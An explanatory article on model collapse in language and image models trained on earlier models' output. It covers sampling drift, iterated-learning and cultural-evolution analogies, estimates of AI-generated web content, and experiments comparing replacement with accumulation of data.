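# Model collapse as a problem of cultural transmission

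## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models

Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content, and eventually of most variety, in generative models trained on the output of earlier models. A generative model is a program that learns the statistical patterns in a body of text or images and then produces new examples with similar patterns. The best-known kind is the language models behind chatbots. Much of their training data, the text they learn from, comes from the public web, and a growing share of the web is model output. Later models will therefore learn partly from synthetic data, meaning data that models produced.

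A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give high probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model supplies only probabilities, not a "best" word, so someone has to choose a rule for picking tokens. That choice strongly affects how fast a chain of models decays.

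A small set of common words makes up most of any text, but most of what a language contains is names, technical terms, odd constructions and little-known facts that each appear very rarely. Statisticians call this rare part of a distribution its tail. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions were on average about as good as a blind guess among 34 equally likely tokens.

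Several models can be trained in sequence, each on text produced by the one before. Each round of training and producing data is called a generation. This resembles human culture, in which people learn their language and skills from what the previous generation said and did. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) makes this comparison for language, and Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, makes it for knowledge in general. In both cases, a learner rebuilds an ability from someone else's output and can't learn what that output no longer contains.

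### The founding study

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They asked what happens to language models once earlier models have written much of the text online. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the data from one generation of models pollute the training set of the next (other authors define the term differently). In early collapse, the model starts to lose information about the tails of the distribution, which is easy to miss because common content dominates any average score. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has far less variance.

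Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three errors that compound over generations. The primary error comes from finite sampling. A dataset holds a limited number of examples, so some rare items will be missing by chance. This error would disappear with infinitely many samples.

More data do not fix the error caused by a model's limited expressiveness. If the data form two separate humps and the model can only represent a single bell curve, the fit will put probability in the empty gap between them. Without other sources of error, only the first model introduces this error, because each later model trains on data from a single bell curve, which it can match exactly.

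The remaining error is imperfect learning, meaning errors the training procedure would make even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, for instance because the optimisation method is biased. A more powerful model does not reliably help, because its extra flexibility may either counteract the noise in the data or compound it.

### How sampling alone removes rare items

Suppose that each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, so that only the sampling error remains. An item has frequency q, and the next dataset consists of M independent draws. Any single draw misses the item with probability 1 − q, so all of them miss it with probability

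(1 − q)^M.

An item with a frequency of one in 1,000 will appear once, on average, in a dataset of 1,000 draws, but the probability that it will not appear at all is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If it is missing, the next model gives it a frequency of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. An item ten times as common has only about a one in 23,000 chance of being lost in the same step.

The process is not biased against rare items. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the same formula and points out that an item's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. Rare items are lost because a share that falls to zero by chance stays there, whereas a chance rise can be reversed. Population geneticists call this effect drift.

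Shumailov and colleagues give a different expression, 1 − q, for the probability of losing an item. This is correct for a chain that runs forever, but readers can easily mistake it for the probability of loss in a single generation. For the item above, the probability is 0.999 if the chain runs forever and 0.37 in one generation.

The larger number comes from how a closed chain ends. As long as two or more items survive, the chance that all M draws land on the same one is tiny but never falls below a fixed minimum, so given enough generations it will happen. From then on, every dataset contains only that item. Each item therefore finishes with a share of either one or zero. Since its average share never changes, its probability of finishing with everything must equal its starting share q, and its probability of extinction is 1 − q. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model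 Collapse in Recursive Training*, reach the same result for a two-item case.

Suresh and colleagues calculated that the number of generations it takes to forget an item grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the item occurred in the original data. Their formula for rare items gives the following probabilities of loss.

| Occurrences in the original data | Lost within 1 generation | Lost within 10 generations | Lost within 100 generations |
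|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.14 |

A word that occurs once in the corpus is at immediate risk of being lost, while a word that occurs a hundred times will probably last more than a hundred generations of models. Real language models lose words more slowly than the idealised copier because, as Aboulalaâ notes, they give every token in the vocabulary some positive probability, so a word missing from one dataset can in principle reappear in a later one. Shumailov and colleagues nevertheless argue that any model able to represent a distribution with all its weight on one point will eventually reach the same end state as the copier, because computers store numbers with finite precision and the chain has only finitely many states. Their argument concerns the limit and does not establish how many generations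 it takes to get there.

### The shrinking bell curve

For continuous data, Shumailov and colleagues prove a companion theorem about Gaussian distributions, which are bell curves defined by their mean and variance. Each generation estimates both from a fixed number of samples, and the next generation's samples come from the resulting curve. Over the generations, the variance falls to zero with probability 1, while the average squared distance between the current curve and the original data grows without limit.

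The first half of the theorem holds even though the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each generation's variance equals the previous generation's on average, because errors multiply along a chain. With 100 samples, an estimate of the variance is typically about 14% too high or too low. One error of each kind multiplies the variance by 1.14 × 0.86, or 0.98. Two generations therefore reduce it by about 2%, and the variance of a typical chain halves in roughly 70 generations. The average over many chains stays constant because a few chains with a run of overestimates reach very large variances and balance the many that shrink. When Suresh and colleagues simulated 25 such chains with 100 samples per generation, the spread tended to zero in every one, each time around a different mean.

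The growing distance from the original is somewhat less dramatic than it sounds, because here too the typical chain differs from the average. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that in almost every chain the distance settles at a finite value. The average keeps rising because increasingly rare chains stray increasingly far. The paper also finds that the variance avoids collapse only if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the number of generations.

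When every generation is trained on the same number of samples, collapse is slower if that number is larger. With 10,000 samples per generation instead of 100, halving the variance takes about 7,000 generations. Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse could be very slow for models that learn near-optimally from large samples. Their conclusion leaves open whether language models learn this way.

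### The language experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters that had already been trained on a large body of text. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each one for another 64 tokens. The continuations formed an artificial dataset the same size as the original, on which they fine-tuned the next model, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole chain five times with different random seeds.

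Before fine-tuning, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on the task. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it to 34. In one version of the chain, which used five passes through the data and kept no original text, the later models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. In the other version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and perplexity rose only slightly, with values of about 32 to 42 in the plots from Shumailov and colleagues. This version also used ten passes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text. In both versions, even the worst models predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. They had learned part of the task from generated text, and after nine generations they were still far from endlessly repeating a single output.

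Over successive generations, more and more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability. Later generations also produced some sequences that the first model would never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues interpret as accumulated errors. The sampling calculation explains the loss of rare items but not these new mistakes, which have to come from the other two errors or from the way the text was picked.

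The continuations of one prompt, about the builders of medieval church towers, became famous. The first model, trained on real articles, wrote about revival architecture, though it placed an 18th-century church in the late 19th century. The next model wrote about St. Peter's Basilica, placing it first in Rome and then in Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the continuation was a long list of languages, and by generation 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The illustration is vivid, but it is one example from a small model whose text was unreliable from the start.

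Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repetition, an old weakness of text generators, caused the whole decline, as lists like these suggest it might have. They penalised repeated phrases during generation. The models then avoided repeats by using less probable continuations, the next generation learned from those, and perplexity doubled compared with the original runs. Suppressing repetition, at least in this crude form, did not stop the decline.

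### What the design leaves open

OPT-125m is tiny compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model instead of training each generation from scratch, citing the carbon emissions of full training. In the main version of the experiment, each new dataset completely replaced the previous one, whereas old text mostly stays on the web. Every generated passage also continued a block of real Wikipedia text, so human writing still influenced each new dataset.

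The experiment's most awkward feature is its use of beam search to pick tokens. At each step, this method extends the five most probable partial passages and keeps the five most probable results, and it finally outputs the most probable passage it has found. According to Aboulalaâ, this works well for translation but badly for open-ended writing, because the most probable text is also the most predictable and often becomes repetitive. Developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it. In a chain of models, beam search systematically skips rare items, whereas a random draw would miss them only by chance. The copying was therefore not neutral, so the (1 − q)^M calculation does not describe it.

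Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, measured how much this matters. They ran similar chains on wikitext-2 with two other small models and six picking rules. After nine generations of beam search, the perplexity of GPT-2 had risen from 29 to 78, and that of the newer SmolLM2 from 13 to 89. They call this collapse unrealistic and dropped beam search from their later tests. Neutral copying, in which tokens are drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities, still roughly doubled GPT-2's perplexity, from 29 to 59, but barely changed SmolLM2's, which rose from 13 to 15.

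Le reran the wikitext-2 experiment on OPT-125m with random draws instead of beam search and without human prompts, so that no real text entered the chain after the start. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, and the training data kept 59% of their rare words, defined as all words outside the 1,000 most frequent. The loss therefore did not require beam search, but favoring probable text made it much worse. When Le trained each generation only on the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when the half was chosen at random.

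## Copying errors and learner biases: the account from cultural evolution

Researchers in cultural evolution study how skills, languages and customs change as people learn them from one another. They distinguish two ways in which a chain of learners can lose what it started with. Learners may copy imperfectly and drop items by accident, which mostly affects rare items. They may also have biases that change the material in the same direction every generation, which can eliminate even a common pattern if learners prefer another one.

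### Skill loss in small populations

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model of imperfect copying to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets. Bone tools had also become rarer on the island. At Rocky Cape there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen 4,000 years ago, and none from about 3,500 years ago.

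In Henrich's model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, typically by an amount α that is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners happen to surpass the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger population makes more attempts, so its best attempt is better, and the next generation copies that one. Skill improves if the number of learners, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if it is below. This threshold is about 1,670 learners for a hard skill with α/β = 8 and about 620 for an easier one with α/β = 7. A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000 will gradually lose the hard skill while still improving the easier one. Henrich estimated that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could learn a given craft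 from one another, and argued that isolation had left too few people to sustain the most complex tools.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the history and the model. They note that bone points are the only artifact archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, so they did not lose their most complex skills first. Vaesen and colleagues also object that skill does not depend on population size if learners copy the most common behavior instead of the best. Of the eight studies they counted that weighed population size against at least one rival explanation, only two found that it predicted cultural complexity.

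Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the model works even if learners copy the most skilled person only some of the time, and that laboratory experiments support the effect of group size. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on one example. Their reply does not answer the objection about bone points, so Tasmania remains a doubtful example. The theory of model collapse does not depend on Tasmania, because researchers can run a chain of models and count what disappears.

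### Drift, with fresh data as migrants

Henrich's learners seek out the best example, but in a chain of language models with no filter, every generated passage goes into the next dataset, good or bad. Genetic drift, which geneticists describe with the Wright–Fisher model, is a closer analogy. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) draws this analogy for language models, with words in place of gene variants. In genetics, migrants from another population can bring lost variants back. Le gives this role to fresh data, meaning text newly written by humans.

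Le tested the analogy on trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it by counting how often three-word sequences occur in the training text. One set of chains started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another from Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and the chains ran for 12 generations. In some chains, a fixed share of every dataset was real sentences from the book, drawn anew each time.

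Le predicted the results without using the trained models. The calculation draws words at random according to their frequencies in the previous dataset, adds the same share of real sentences, and has no adjustable parameters. The table shows the results for Darwin, with rare words counted as a share of those in the first dataset.

| Fresh text in each dataset | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Rare words kept after 12 generations | Kept according to drift | Perplexity compared with the start |
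|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.3 times |

The *Moby-Dick* chains gave similar results, and the prediction was off by at most 0.03 in every generation of both books. This close match is not very surprising, because a trigram model consists of word counts, so apart from chance, the text it generates should have nearly the same word frequencies as the text it learned from. The match shows that chance alone explains the loss of words in this kind of model.

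It doesn't explain the damage to word order. By generation 12, the chain without fresh text was producing strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". Most of these are ordinary words from Darwin's book, but they no longer form grammatical sentences.

Neural networks can be worse at copying. Le also trained a small network that generates text letter by letter, starting from scratch in each generation. After six generations without fresh text, it had kept only 4% of the rare words, because it misspelled most of them the first time it copied them. With 30% fresh text, it kept 41%.

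### Why OPT-125m kept more than predicted

The pretrained model OPT-125m, by contrast, kept more rare words than drift predicted. In Le's chain without real text, it kept slightly fewer than predicted at the first copy (75% instead of 78%), but after ten generations it still had 59% of them, instead of the predicted 33%. Some rare words must have come from outside the chain's datasets.

Le's explanation is that every generation started again from the original OPT-125m, which had already learned many rare words from Meta's training data. A word that vanished from the chain's text could therefore come back.

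Le tested this on abstracts of research papers from 2023 to 2026, which are too recent for OPT-125m to have seen in pretraining. Each dataset contained 30% fresh text. Some chains restarted from the original model in every generation, while others continued training the previous generation's model. In the chains that restarted, the probability of a rare word typically levelled off at about 62% of its probability under a model trained only on fresh text. In the chains that carried their models forward, the figure was about 44% and still falling. This supports Le's explanation, although repeated training on generated text may also harm a model in ways unrelated to rare words.

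The result affects how to interpret the many experiments that restart from the same pretrained model in each generation. Restarting separates the effect of the data from changes in the model, but it also gives every generation the same human knowledge from pretraining, so the measured losses may be smaller than they would be in a chain without it.

### Where a chain with fresh data settles

Le describes the balance between loss and supply with a short formula. Let φ be the probability that one generation's fresh data contain a given item. Let σ be the transmission fidelity, the probability that an item held by one generation passes intact to the next. If a generation holds a share q of all items, and the facts themselves do not change, the next generation holds

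φ + (1 − φ)σq.

The fresh data supply a share φ. Of the remaining items, the next generation gets those that the previous one held and copying preserved. The share stops changing when it reaches

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ).

With φ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8, q* is 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77. A chain that starts with every item has 88% of them after one generation, 82% after two, and eventually about 77%. Without fresh data, the same chain would have 7% after 12 generations and would eventually lose everything. With fresh data but no copying, it would have only 40%. Most of the benefit of fresh data therefore comes from combining them with imperfect but fairly good copies.

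These values are close to those of the Darwin chain with 30% fresh text, which kept 75%. However, σ varies with the share of fresh text, so it is not a fixed property of a model. If the Darwin chains had settled by generation 12, their results imply a σ of 0.82 with 10% fresh text, 0.78 with 30% and 0.76 with 50%. More fresh text leaves less room in the dataset for copied text, so a copied word can drop out more easily. Le therefore relies on the full drift calculation for trigram models and uses the formula to explain the general pattern.

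### Biased learners

Drift reduces variety without favoring any particular outcome, but Yoon and colleagues found losses with a clear direction when they repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. The outcome depended mainly on guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. A low setting made the pictures blurrier in each round, while a high one exaggerated some features and produced repetitive patterns. They could match the trend at the high setting with a model from animal breeding in which only the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail "reproduce". The bias in this case came from how they generated the pictures, but it can also come from the learner.

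Psychologists and linguists study such pushes through iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of the previous one. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025) traces the method back at least to Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had people reproduce a story or picture from memory and passed each reproduction to the next person. Later researchers modelled the learners as Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data, and combines it with the data to get a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis afterwards.

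Suppose all such learners share the same prior, and each picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and then produces data for the next. In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish proved that, in the long run, the probability that a learner in this chain holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. Smith cautions that the outcome matches the prior exactly only in restricted cases, though it reflects the prior more generally.

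Suppose a language can follow rule A or rule B, and learners give A a prior probability of 0.9. Each learner hears one example, which fits the speaker's rule 80% of the time and the other rule 20% of the time. The first speaker uses rule B.

- If the learner hears an example that fits B, the posterior probability of A is (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69.
- If the example happens to fit A, the same calculation gives about 0.97.
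- The learner therefore adopts A with probability 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.97, or about 0.75.

The probability rises to 0.87 for the next learner and settles at 0.90, the same as the prior. Rule B was universal at the start, so rarity did not cause its decline.

Giving each learner more data slows this process but does not change its long-run result. If each learner hears ten examples instead of one, the first learner adopts A with probability 0.07. After ten generations the probability is about 0.50, and in the long run it is still 0.90.

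Fresh data can limit a bias, but only if learners see enough of them to overcome their expectations. If each learner has a 30% chance of hearing all ten examples from a human who uses rule B, the long-run probability of A falls from 0.90 to about 0.20. If each learner hears one example instead of ten, the same 30% chance lowers it only to 0.85.

Experiments with people provide evidence for this kind of convergence. In a 2007 study by Kalish and colleagues, summarized in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, each participant learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. Within one to four generations, the chains converged on a rising straight line, whatever relationship they started with. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied the Bayesian theory to language models and reported that experiments with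 several models supported the theory's predictions.

### Language also has to communicate

A bias toward what is easy to learn can't by itself explain human language. The easiest language to learn would have one word for everything, which would make it useless. A language with an unrelated word for every possible message would be precise, but nobody could learn it from a limited number of examples. Human languages avoid both problems by being compositional, meaning they build messages from reusable parts, as in "red square" and "blue square". Kirby and colleagues showed in 2015 that chains of learners develop compositional languages if they have to communicate as well as learn, but that their languages degenerate if they only have to learn.

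Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) applied this work to generative models in *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, a one-page letter published in *Nature* on September 19, 2024. Databases also list the letter as *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, which mistakenly credits the letter to Shumailov and colleagues, summarizes it as arguing that the trade-off between simple and expressive language explains why models degrade when they train on their own output. When a model trains on another model's text, there is pressure for the text to be learnable but none for it to communicate, because nobody has to understand it before it enters the dataset.

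### A test on larger language models

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, published in May 2026, tests this idea on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about seven billion parameters each. In every generation, the previous model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. They ran each condition for ten generations and repeated it five times.

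The researchers made five predictions but considered only one unique to the cultural theory. If learners simplify a language without having to communicate, its compositionality should first rise, as the language becomes more systematic, and then fall as it degenerates. Ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only a decline. The researchers measured compositionality by checking whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar grammatical structures, and human text scored 0.43.

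They also compared two filters that each kept 70% of the generated passages. The random filter chose them by chance. The quality filter used a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, to score each passage on its consistency and on how well it supported question answering and summarization. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Starting text and filter | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
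| Natural text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Natural text, random filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Natural text, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The later decline and the benefit of the quality filter are clear, but the early rise is weaker evidence because the models may simply have been removing irregularities in natural text. To test this, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with no irregular forms. Compositionality rose there too, but by 0.02 instead of 0.06. This suggests that removing irregularities does not fully explain the rise, though it may explain most of it.

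The filter may have preserved structure simply by removing garbled text, rather than by creating a need to communicate. In a conversation, two parties adapt to each other until they understand one another, whereas LLaMA-2-13B only marked finished passages, and the researchers acknowledge that it was a one-way judge. The random filter shows that discarding 30% of the passages is not enough to preserve structure, but it doesn't separate the effect of useful communication from that of general text quality. A filter based on fluency alone would have helped to separate them. When the researchers replaced the judge with Flan-T5-XL, a model from a different family, compositionality ended at 0.47, so the benefit does not depend on using two LLaMA models.

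Verbs provide better evidence for learner bias. In the unfiltered LLaMA-2-7B chain, the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by generation 3, while "went" mostly survived to generation 10. German and Turkish also became more regular. Random sampling can remove "wrung", but unlike a preference for general rules, it doesn't explain why regular forms replaced irregular ones so consistently.

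However, the Bayesian theorem does not strictly apply to these models. The researchers call the link a "structural correspondence" and say that nobody yet knows when fine-tuning resembles drawing a hypothesis from a posterior. It is also unclear what counts as a model's prior, since both its design and everything it learned in pretraining matter. Le's experiments suggest that pretrained knowledge can restore rare words, so starting from the same model each time may protect some kinds of variety even as it pushes the language toward regularity.

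The researchers added another bias by generating text with settings that favor probable words. Compositionality ended at 0.24 when they strengthened this preference and at 0.37 when they weakened it. Some of the decline therefore comes from the settings, and we can't tell from the experiment how much comes from the learner alone.

In most texts, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to r^−α, where r is its rank from most to least common and α is the Zipf exponent. In the paper, the exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which means that common words became less dominant. At 1.07, the most common word is about 1,600 times as frequent as the thousandth, compared with about 290 times at 0.82. The researchers interpret the fall as a narrowing of the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have narrowed if the rarest words vanished completely, but establishing that requires a count of the words that remain.

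The researchers' analysis of grammar gives more direct evidence of narrowing. They tracked 50 sentence constructions and measured their variety by entropy, which falls as fewer constructions account for more of the text. After ten generations without a filter, the rarest quarter of the constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, and basic sentence patterns after almost nine.

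## Whether AI text on the web will degrade future models

In most laboratory chains, each model gets much or all of its training text from the model before it. The web mixes old and new text by people and many different models, and developers choose which of it to train on. The risk to future models therefore depends on how much AI text the web contains and what developers do with it.

### How much of the web AI has written

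Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages contained text generated or edited by AI in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training text. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

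AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a given site and how important those sites are. On the lowest-ranked 90% of sites, 27.5% of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the several hundred highest-ranked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. A developer who favors well-known sites will therefore collect less AI text. But the lowest ranks include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a financial planner in Argentina, and small sites like these may be the only source of some rare facts, so leaving them out to avoid AI text could also remove part of the tail.

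*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay for Pew Research Center, reports a much lower figure, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 pages from July 2026. The gap widens when only English pages are compared. Pew's sample contains only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for English-only pages, against 17.0% for pages with no English.

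Two differences in method could explain much of the gap. Visokay and colleagues exclude pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which make up about 42% of Common Crawl's captures. Pew's published method mentions no such limit. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of these pages and none contained AI text, the 33% would fall to 19%. Visokay and colleagues also correct for detector errors, while Pew reports the share of pages flagged. Both teams used Open Pangram, which caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text in benchmark tests. At that rate, with 1% false alarms, it would flag about 15% of pages in a sample where 19% contained AI text.

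Edited text may account for some of the rest. Detectors differ widely on text that people and AI wrote together. In one benchmark, Open Pangram flagged 94% of such texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. The teams also set different thresholds. On English-only pages from before 2022, nearly all of them written by people, Visokay and colleagues' version wrongly flagged 4.5%, compared with about 1% for Pew's.

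The uncertainty in the 24% estimate is larger than its published range of 22.9% to 24.4%. Binoculars did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate rests mainly on Open Pangram. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in the one available non-English benchmark, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages no benchmark covered.

New pages contain much more AI text than the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, Pew Research Center notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. The difference between new and existing text matters for model collapse because the old pages are still online.

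### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the *Nature* experiment, each generation's text replaced most or all of the previous text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the text accumulates instead. The team trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size. In some chains, the next model trained only on this new dataset, and in others, it trained on the original stories and everything generated since. Every model started from scratch, so pretrained knowledge could not hide the losses.

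Error on held-out stories rose with each generation under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran another chain in which the datasets grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the extra data alone did not explain the benefit of keeping the original text.

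A linear regression model shows why. Each generation fits a line, or its equivalent in many dimensions, to noisy data and then generates new data from the fit. With replacement, every generation adds as much error as the first. With accumulation, the batch from step i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much. Error is the square of that movement, so step i adds 1/i² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows the total error as a multiple of the first model's.

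| Generation | Replacement, fixed size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found the same contrast for the shrinking bell curve. If each generation adds 100 samples to the earlier ones, the average variance settles at about 98% of its original value. They also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on a set of instructions and responses. Error rose when each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, and stayed stable when the text accumulated.

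Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a chain of image generators on photographs of faces, and error kept rising even though the original photographs stayed in the data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared, which shows that models can stop producing rare items that remain in their training data.

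Le's chains of word-counting models show the distinction in text. When Le kept all past data, every rare word stayed in the dataset, but after 12 generations perplexity had risen by a factor of 1.3 for Darwin's book and 1.4 for Melville's.

Accumulation also requires a training set that grows forever. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a setup in which all data stay available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose more than with full accumulation and less than with replacement, and in most cases it levelled off. This setup is probably closer to what a developer with limited computing power would do. It also brings back the sampling problem, because a model may never see a rare fact that is still in the pool.

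These experiments leave out newly written human text, which makes them pessimistic in one respect. *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu et al., 2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, a constant share of real data is enough to make a chain converge, though the resulting model may still be worse than one trained only on real data.

### When more data stops helping

Developers expect larger datasets to produce better models, so an error that merely stays bounded could still be costly. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use "collapse" for this failure, in which additional data no longer improve the model. They study a regression model trained once on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. For large datasets, its error is approximately

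σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term is ordinary sampling error. It depends on the noise σ² and the number of input variables d, and it shrinks as the number of examples n grows. In the second term, p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how wrong the synthetic data are. This term does not shrink as n grows, so adding examples cannot bring the total error below it. The next table uses σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 0.5, a value Dohmatob and colleagues label low quality.

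| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01005 | 0.015 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 0.0051 |
| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 0.0050 |

With 1% synthetic data, the first hundredfold increase in examples cuts the error by a factor of about 67, and the second by a factor of only about 3. With 10%, the second increase barely reduces the error. Any fixed share of synthetic data puts a floor under the error, but when the share is small, the floor is so low that it matters only for enormous datasets. The 1% that the paper's abstract says can cause collapse and the 0.1% that *Context Collapse* cites are therefore not thresholds.

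Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the error floor but does not remove it unless the weight goes to zero. It also requires knowing which examples are synthetic, which is hard to determine for text from the web.

This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found no collapse even as the synthetic share of the data approached 100%. The two results assume different sources of synthetic data. In the accumulation model, each generator learns from the data in the chain, so a larger original dataset makes the generators more accurate and lowers the error of the whole chain. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the generator's inaccuracy c² fixed however much data the next model gets. Their assumption fits old text from weak chatbots, which stays on the web with all its mistakes, but it fits less well if newer and better models write most of the AI text.

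The researchers' test on language models found a milder effect than their theory predicts. They trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of short stories and synthetic versions of them. More synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data, but the researchers did not observe a plateau, which they predict will eventually follow.

Both teams' language experiments started from AI-written stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and another model, Mixtral, wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used as real data. Children's stories in simple English also contain few rare facts that a model could lose. These experiments are informative about average error, but they are a poor test of whether a web full of AI text leads to the loss of rare human knowledge.

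### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute is about words. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- a catastrophic rise in error
- any rise in error compared with real data alone
- error that grows without limit
- variance that shrinks toward zero
- a change in how much additional data help
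- the loss or blending of whole groups of data
- the disappearance of rare data
- the appearance of invented content

The same experiment can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. One team trained a chain of face generators whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped rising.

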